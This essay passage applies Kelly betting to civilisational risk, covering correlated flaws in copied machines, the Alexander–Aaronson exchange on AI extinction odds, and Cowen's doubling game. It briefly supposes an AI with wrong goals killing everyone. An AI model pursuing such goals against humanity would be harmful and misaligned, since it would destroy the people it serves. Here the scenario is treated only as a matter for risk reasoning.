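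Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from testing. The rule of three assumes independent trials, and giving 300 copies the same request is closer to running one trial than 300. A second copy is also a poor mentor, because it will tend to find the same situations familiar and make the same mistakes.

Copies do have one advantage over a group of different machines. When the first copy fails, engineers can correct or withdraw all the others. If the flaw causes failures one at a time, the owner may lose one robot and save the other 9,999. But if a software update triggers the flaw in every copy overnight, engineers have no time to learn from the first failure.

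### Kelly arguments about civilisation

Some writers have applied Kelly's rule to all of humanity, which can't be replaced if it is lost. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he does not fully accept the scenario in which an AI with the wrong goals kills everyone. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to Aaronson's case for being less hostile to AI development.

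Alexander thinks that a technology that could destroy the world needs different treatment from other technologies. If people try ten inventions like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a few people may die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If they try ten inventions like AI with the same odds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that everyone is dead. He grants that every technology carries some risk, and imagines a one in 100 billion chance that the first vaccination would create a germ that killed everybody. He also agrees that it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI and humanity died of something else a century or two later.

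The calculation depends heavily on the probability assigned to each invention. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson puts the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all humans at 2 per cent. He says, only half seriously, that he took the geometric mean of the 50 per cent that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might. At 2 per cent each, humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten such inventions. The risk is still frightening, but survival is far more likely than at 50 per cent each, where the chance is 1 in 1,024.

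Kelly's rule also fails to distinguish AI from vaccination. If extinction counts as zero wealth, expected log wealth is minus infinity whether the chance of extinction is one in 100 billion or one in two. Refusing every new technology gives the same result, since an asteroid or a pandemic could still end humanity.

Comparing probabilities of survival is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century, and that a new technology would end this risk for good but has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. If people use it now, they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If they never use it, their chance of having survived stays above 90 per cent for about a thousand years and then falls below it. But if a century of research could halve the danger of the technology, people who waited a century before using it would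 have a 94 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Alexander's warning supports this kind of delay better than it supports permanent refusal.

One could also object that research is a series of bets. Developers can build a small system, study its failures and then decide whether to build a larger one, as a gambler raises her stake when her wealth grows. This works as long as the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones.

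*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that the best reasons for following Kelly's rule depend on having logarithmic utility. It rejects the common defence that one should maximise expected value in a single bet and follow Kelly in repeated ones. Samuelson's bettor with linear utility is a counterexample to that defence, because she stakes everything however many rounds there are.

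The same disagreement appears in the debate about longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future. In one version of Cowen's game, each round has a 90 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. After 200 rounds the expected value has grown by a factor of about 10^51, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 1.4 billion. A supporter of ergodicity economics would object that there is only one history of the world.

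Someone who values every life equally can reply that her calculation already includes the near-certain destruction. If she finds the result unacceptable, she can adopt a utility function that gives less weight to each further doubling. But saving a life would then matter less in a world that already has many people, which many longtermists reject. The growth rule has the same implication, because it too measures a gain in proportion to what already exists. Following it would also mean refusing the game even if the chance of destruction were one in a billion.

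Cowen's game is unusual because its prize doubles every round. If there is a limit to how good a century can be, humanity is more like the delivery robot, whose surviving copies can't earn enough to make up for the destroyed ones. Humanity can expect about 99 more centuries if the risk of extinction is 1 per cent per century, and about 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Even someone with linear utility would then give up as much as 90 per cent of the value of every future century to reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.
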